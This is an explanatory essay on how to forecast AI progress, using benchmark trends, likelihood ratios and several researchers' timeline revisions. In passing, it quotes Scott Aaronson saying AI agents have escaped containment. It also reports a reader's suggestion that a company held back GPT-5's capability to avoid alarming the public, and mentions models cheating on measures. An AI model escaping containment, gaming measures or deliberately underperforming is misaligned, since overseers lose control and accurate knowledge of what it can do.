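Long-term expectations about AI were a poor guide to how accurately people forecast the near term. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the 2025 questions than people who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of general intelligence.

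Knowledge of the field helped in the 2022 tournament, at least on AI questions, but the experts' advantage has become less clear on the newer panel. In late 2025, when experts and superforecasters disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. By the following spring, superforecasters expected both the eight-hour horizon and artificial general intelligence to arrive sooner than experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 among experts.

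Forecasters differed most clearly in how they used past data. Several participants who underestimated Cybench wrote that the test looked hard, without working out how fast scores had been rising. On RE-Bench, some made the opposite mistake and predicted scores above about 1.8, the highest its tasks allow. Todd blames some early errors on taking small percentage gains at face value, and reports more accurate forecasts after correcting for this and giving more weight to the recent trend.

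All of this evidence rests on very few questions. Only ten questions in AI Digest's survey produced an answer. If 421 people guessed high or low on ten questions by tossing a coin, four or five of them would get at least nine right, so third place is encouraging but does not prove skill. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that the whole field has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Many questions from the 2022 tournament will stay open until 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers cannot check before then whether people who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over five to eight years.

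The questions also overlap. The success of reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so five correct benchmark forecasts may reflect a single good guess about reasoning models. And nearly all the recent questions cover a period of rapid progress. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have scored well from late 2024 onwards but badly in the year after GPT-4, when the best models hardly improved.

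## How should a forecaster combine impressions with measured trends?

A forecaster has to notice a real change of pace without mistaking each dull launch for one. One way to do that has five steps:

1. State exactly what the forecast is about, and choose the data series closest to it.
2. Extend that series at two or more plausible rates, and reserve some probability for a break in the trend.
3. Ask how much likelier each impression would be if progress had slowed than if it had not.
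4. Work out how long a slowdown would take to show in the data.
5. Replace loose impressions with small tests.

The example in steps two to four is a forecast of the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2027. Its probabilities are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

### Choosing the series

People who argue about AI progress are often forecasting different things. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI all day, because Jim had one and saw nothing like what Patel described.

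In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely accepted Jim's experience. Patel said that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The prediction depended on how soon AI could do AI research. Jim's report is good evidence about how useful AI is in Jim's job, but it provides little evidence about AI research.

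| What the forecast is about | Nearest series | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best models | Capability index, time horizon | Both lean towards mathematics and programming |
| Reliability without supervision | Success rates on real requests, repeated-answer tests | Few companies publish them |
| Time that AI saves | Randomised trials | Small samples, and people who refuse to work without AI |
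| Adoption | Business surveys, AI companies' revenue | Surveys miss heavier use by existing users |

Using a series from the wrong row can cause a larger error than any mistake in the later steps. For example, Naam's comparison suggests that agents inside AI companies can reliably work alone for at most a tenth as long as METR's chart indicates.

### Extending it at more than one rate

When forecasting test scores, the choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of rate. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025. Nine more months at the same rate would have given about 70 per cent if measured in percentage points, or about 90 per cent if measured in log-odds. The actual score in September 2026 was 94 per cent. This is one test picked with hindsight, but the percentage-point method was bound to fail eventually, since it predicts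 a score above 100 per cent by the middle of 2027.

The capability index needs no such conversion. Lewis would object that its units may not be equal. A forecaster can avoid part of that problem by predicting the score itself, which anyone can check, and separately forecasting what the score will mean for people's work. With time horizons, extrapolating the growth is safer than relying on the level, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the level.

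In November 2026 the record on the index was 174. Three paths from there give these scores a year later:

| Path | Points a year | Score in November 2027 | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown to half the recent average | 7 | 181 | 20% |
| Average pace since September 2024 | 14 | 188 | 50% |
| Pace of Anthropic's best models since September 2025 | 24 | 198 | 30% |

The starting point is uncertain too. The record was about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, and if that gap was partly luck, all three results should be lower.

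Todd made many early forecasts by compromising between a steady path and a fast one, and they proved too low. Such a compromise, here a prediction of 193, also hides how uncertain the forecaster is. Suppose scores scatter around each path with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecast of 193 with the same standard deviation implies a 68 per cent chance of a score between 190 and 196. With the weights in the table, the chance is only 20 per cent, because 193 lies between the two most likely outcomes.

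Keeping the paths separate gives a median score of 189, with a 10% chance each of a score below 181 or above 199. It also makes the forecast easier to revise, since new evidence changes the weights but not the paths.

### Turning an impression into a number

A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that progress has reached a plateau, meaning, as in the table's first row, that the pace has halved. The forecaster starts by giving this claim a 20 per cent probability, called the prior probability.

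Suppose the next flagship model disappoints most reviewers. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.7 if there is a plateau and 0.4 if the trend is continuing. The second figure can't be very low, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both disappointed many people while the index kept rising. Bayes' rule then gives

chance of a plateau = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.46 = 30%

The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, so bad reviews are a reason to worry a little more. Next, Epoch AI publishes the model's score, and it is on trend. The forecaster gives that a probability of 0.1 under a plateau and 0.6 otherwise:

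chance of a plateau = (0.30 × 0.1) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 7%

The score counts for more than the reviews because it is six times as likely under one claim as under the other.

The forecaster should also update after good reviews, using the same numbers. If the probability of disappointment is 0.7 with a plateau and 0.4 without one, the probability of a warm reception is 0.3 with a plateau and 0.6 without one, so a warm reception lowers the chance of a plateau from 20 to 11 per cent. Someone who becomes more sceptical after each bad launch but ignores the good ones will end up predicting a plateau whatever happens, while an enthusiast who counts only the good launches will never notice a plateau.

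If five well-known commentators all pan the model, the chance of a plateau is still close to 30 per cent. The five watched the same launch, saw the same published scores, tried the same product and probably read one another, so once the forecaster knows that the model disappointed the first reviewer, the other four opinions are to be expected. If each opinion were separate evidence with a ratio of 1.75, the combined ratio would be 1.75⁵, or about 16, and the chance of a plateau would rise from 20 to 80 per cent.

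A forecaster should weight a fifth reviewer's impression by how much that reviewer saw that the first four did not. A programmer who tried the model on a private code base and a doctor who tried it on old case notes each add new evidence. But they both tried the same model, so they can't tell whether progress has slowed everywhere or only at the company that made it. The forecaster needs evidence from the company's rivals to distinguish the two.

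Measurements can overlap in the same way. The capability index and METR's time horizon both depend heavily on programming, so a good result on one makes a good result on the other likely. A forecaster who multiplies their ratios will therefore be overconfident.

### How soon a slowdown would show

If growth falls from 14 index points a year to 7, the new trend falls behind the old one by 7 points a year. With a standard deviation of 3 points around the trend, roughly what Epoch AI's range for its trend line implies, the gap reaches two standard deviations, or 6 points, after about ten months. If growth stopped completely, the gap would reach 6 points in about five months.

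This limits what an on-trend score can prove. For a score exactly on the old trend, and bell-shaped scatter, the likelihood ratio in favour of continued progress is

exp(gap² / (2 × scatter²))

The last column below starts from the 30 per cent that the forecaster reached after the bad reviews:

| Months since the supposed slowdown | Gap in points | Ratio in favour of continued progress | Chance of a plateau after an on-trend score |
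|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 27% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6% |
| 12 | 7 | 15 | 3% |

The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 in the earlier example, a ratio of six, therefore make sense only for a slowdown that began about ten months before. If the supposed slowdown is three months old, the good score should lower the chance of a plateau only from 30 to 27 per cent. A defender of the trend who cites one such score makes much the same mistake as the critics who relied on one launch.

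In practice, detection takes longer, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and knows when it broke. The forecaster may also get a false alarm. If the trend hasn't changed and seven new models come out in a year, there is about a 15 per cent chance that one or more will score at least two standard deviations below it.

By this standard, the shortfall of about two and a half points in late August 2026 was too small to support any conclusion. The November score of 174 was two standard deviations above the line, which is some evidence that the pace has increased, but it is a single reading. If growth has risen from 14 to 24 points a year, the gap should take about seven months to reach two standard deviations.

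### Making impressions measurable

The simplest way for a forecaster who uses AI at work to improve on a general feeling is to keep a private set of about 30 real jobs, each with a note of what would count as success. The set should stay private so that the jobs don't leak into training data, and fixed so that the forecaster doesn't choose harder jobs as models improve. It needs some jobs that today's model fails, because a test can become too easy to show much, as ZeroPath's internal test did. Harder jobs that turn up later belong in a second set.

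The next improvement is to compare models without knowing which is which. A colleague removes the models' names and shuffles the answers, and the forecaster picks the better answer for each job. The older model should be about a year old, because successive releases are often too similar to tell apart with 30 jobs. Companies withdraw old models, so it helps to save the answers now.

If two models were equally good, the newer one would win 20 or more of the 30 comparisons only 5 per cent of the time, so 20 wins is reasonable evidence of progress. If the newer model's answer is better on 70 per cent of such jobs, it will get at least 20 wins about 73 per cent of the time. A result of 16 to 14 does not show that progress has stopped.

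Both models should run at the settings the forecaster normally uses. Recording how long each answer takes to check and correct is also useful.

Finally, the forecaster should write down predictions before a release. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about people who insist that "no one ever denied that" AI could do its latest feat, when they had denied it themselves. He writes that twenty years ago, even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Now that both have happened, some of those colleagues ask for a different sign that it is time to panic.

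A useful prediction includes a number and a date, such as "the new model will succeed at 18 of my 30 jobs by March". The forecaster should also write down how likely a disappointing launch would be if progress has plateaued and if it has not. That fixes the likelihood ratio before anyone knows which hypothesis the launch will support.

### Greenblatt after GPT-5

In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast of when AI would be able to do all AI research and development. He lowered the probability of this happening by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to about 15, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45.

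We can calculate the likelihood ratio that each change implies from these figures. The first change is the right response to evidence that is 1.9 times as likely if the early date is wrong as if it is right. The second requires a ratio of only 1.2.

A reader on Redwood Research's blog suggested that Greenblatt had overreacted to a single model. The reader said GPT-5 might have been unimpressive because OpenAI wanted to match its competitors as cheaply as possible, or to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied that he had changed his view mostly because of the rest of 2025, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

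The reply is convincing, because a ratio of 1.9 is a modest response to how far GPT-5 fell short of what Greenblatt had thought possible. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. He had thought this might produce a time horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Greenblatt's choice of growth rate was less successful. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days, roughly midway between that year's 135 days and the long-run 210. For AI to do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave this about a one in four chance. Over the next eight or nine months, up to the preview of Claude Mythos, METR's 80 per cent horizon rose from 25 minutes to just over three hours, doubling every 85 to 95 days.

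One commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5's horizon drew a narrower conclusion from the same result, taking the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right, since even the preview of Claude Mythos reached only about three hours the following spring. But missing the fastest forecast is not a sign of a slowdown, and the ordinary trend still held.

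### A forecast that combines trials, surveys and judgement

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) combined impressions with data in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their earlier model relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that point, so they added data on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each author then chose how much weight to give each method.

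Estimates of uplift varied widely. METR's second trial measured 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably too low because enthusiasts stayed away. Anthropic's staff had estimated 4 times on average in an April survey, which is probably too high. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole, and Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially and that the engineers become dispensable at an uplift of 20. Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 5 months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The same calculation from August 2026 with other starting points gives:

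| Current uplift | Source | Date at which uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgement | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

Choosing between the trial and the survey therefore moves the date by about a year and a half. The surveys were more useful for estimating the growth rate. Staff estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and if people exaggerated by a similar amount each time, most of that growth was real. Kokotajlo still chose a slower rate than the surveys implied, partly in deference to two colleagues who had a different sense of the pace.

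Three months later METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 per cent. They all now expect AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

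The model was revised by running many simulated futures and keeping only those that matched METR's estimate, a brute-force way of applying Bayes' rule. The median date was then February 2027. It moved later when the simulations also had to show a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026.

A revision this large needs very strong evidence. A forecaster who starts at 4 per cent and considers METR's finding seven times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't should end up at 23 per cent. To end up above 50 per cent, the forecaster would have to consider the finding more than 24 times as likely. METR considered its own estimate very uncertain, and the public can't see most of the strongest evidence. Still, a result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model, and Lifland and colleagues were right to look for errors in theirs.

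They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods, like the five commentators at the same launch, aren't fully independent: they rely largely on Anthropic's data, its employees' estimates or METR's report about the company.

### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

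Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel also cited METR's report, Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, and spending on coding agents at OpenAI, where the top tenth of users among researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

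These reasons deserve different weights. The mathematical results are strong evidence, because almost nobody who expected slow progress would have predicted them. The spending shows how much researchers use agents, which is weaker evidence of how much the agents help them. METR's report and the figures on Claude both concern Anthropic, so they partly overlap as evidence.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has learned to prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Companies mainly want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone learns a new theory from them.

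That answer is an argument by analogy, and no data series in the evidence measures it directly. A forecaster could accept everything Patel writes about mathematics and still give the analogy, say, a 50% chance of holding, which would make the final prediction much less probable.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) keeps such steps apart by asking two questions about METR's findings. Davidson took the findings as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research earlier, but as only moderate evidence on whether that automation would then make progress accelerate until it produced superintelligence.

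### The case against extrapolation

Trends end, and there are specific reasons why this one might. They affect different parts of the calculation.

Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029. The effect of a slowdown would depend on how much of AI progress comes from better software. Cotra treats the pace of progress as the sum of growth in training computation and growth in software efficiency. In that framework, if computation keeps growing at the same rate, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. This implies that software originally supplied between half and two-thirds of the total.

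With those shares, halving the growth of computing power would cut the overall pace by a sixth to a quarter, so the index would rise by 10.5 to 11.7 points a year instead of 14. The actual slowdown would be larger, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computation matter equally, so doubling the rate of software progress on the same machines takes four times the labour.

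Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this limit. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, so a shortage of computing power had not yet prevented extra labour from helping, though it could later.

Limits on data look weaker than they did. Patel cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and model-generated text. Machine-learning researchers, and perhaps AI systems, can do that work without experts from other fields. However, the study covers only public data and pretraining.

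The third limit is verification. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that much of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first is a poor example, because a system that pursued only better text prediction could have missed the invention of reasoning models.

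If Wu is right, the index could keep rising for some time, because it consists largely of tasks with clear answers. Gains in work that needs judgement would be smaller. This objection therefore belongs more in step one, as a reason not to use the index to forecast usefulness, than in the weight for a slowdown.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a much longer forecast than Patel, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). The main disagreement is over how likely a feedback loop is in which AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, and so produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

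Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so this is not a prediction of a plateau. In the table of paths, Erdil's view would reduce the weight on a fourth row, with growth far above 24 points a year, but it gives no reason to move that weight to the slowdown.

Any such limit matters more in a long forecast than in a short one. Suppose that each year brings a 20 per cent chance that the pace will halve, whatever the cause:

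| Years ahead | Chance that the old pace has lasted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |

Based on the same belief about limits, a forecaster should bet that the trend will hold in 2027 but break before 2031. If computing power is likely to become scarce around 2029, the forecaster should assign a lower yearly chance of a break before then and a higher one afterwards.
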